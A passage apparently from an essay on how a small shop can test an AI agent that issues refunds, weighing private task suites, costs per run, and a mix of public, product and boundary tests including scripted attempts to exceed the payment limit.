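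A small private suite is affordable. Testing two configurations on fifty refund tasks, with three attempts at each task, takes 300 runs. These would cost about $550 at the average price Kapoor and colleagues paid, a little under $2 per run. That is probably much less than the cost of the staff time needed to write the tasks. Fifty tasks can reveal only large differences between configurations, but they can expose a misunderstanding of the refund rules. The main weakness is that nobody outside the shop checks the verifier. An accountant or another outsider could review a sample of the runs, including some that passed.

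A third approach keeps a fixed public core and adds product and boundary suites. The core lets the shop compare its agent with others and with last year's version. The product suite covers the work its customers request, and the boundary suite covers attacks, faults and permissions. If the public and private tests rank two agents in opposite orders, the shop has a reason to look for a faulty verifier or an unusual task mix. The drawback is that the shop must maintain three sets of tests, and few small shops could build a good attack suite.

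This combination is still the best choice for an agent that can spend money, and a small shop doesn't have to build all of it. The shop can use published results as the public core, write 50 refund tasks, and adapt a few attacks from a public suite. It should begin with a dozen scripted attempts to exceed the payment limit, because they need no language model and can prevent the most expensive mistakes. An agent that only drafts replies for a person to approve can't issue a refund by itself, so for that product the shop could fund private tasks first.
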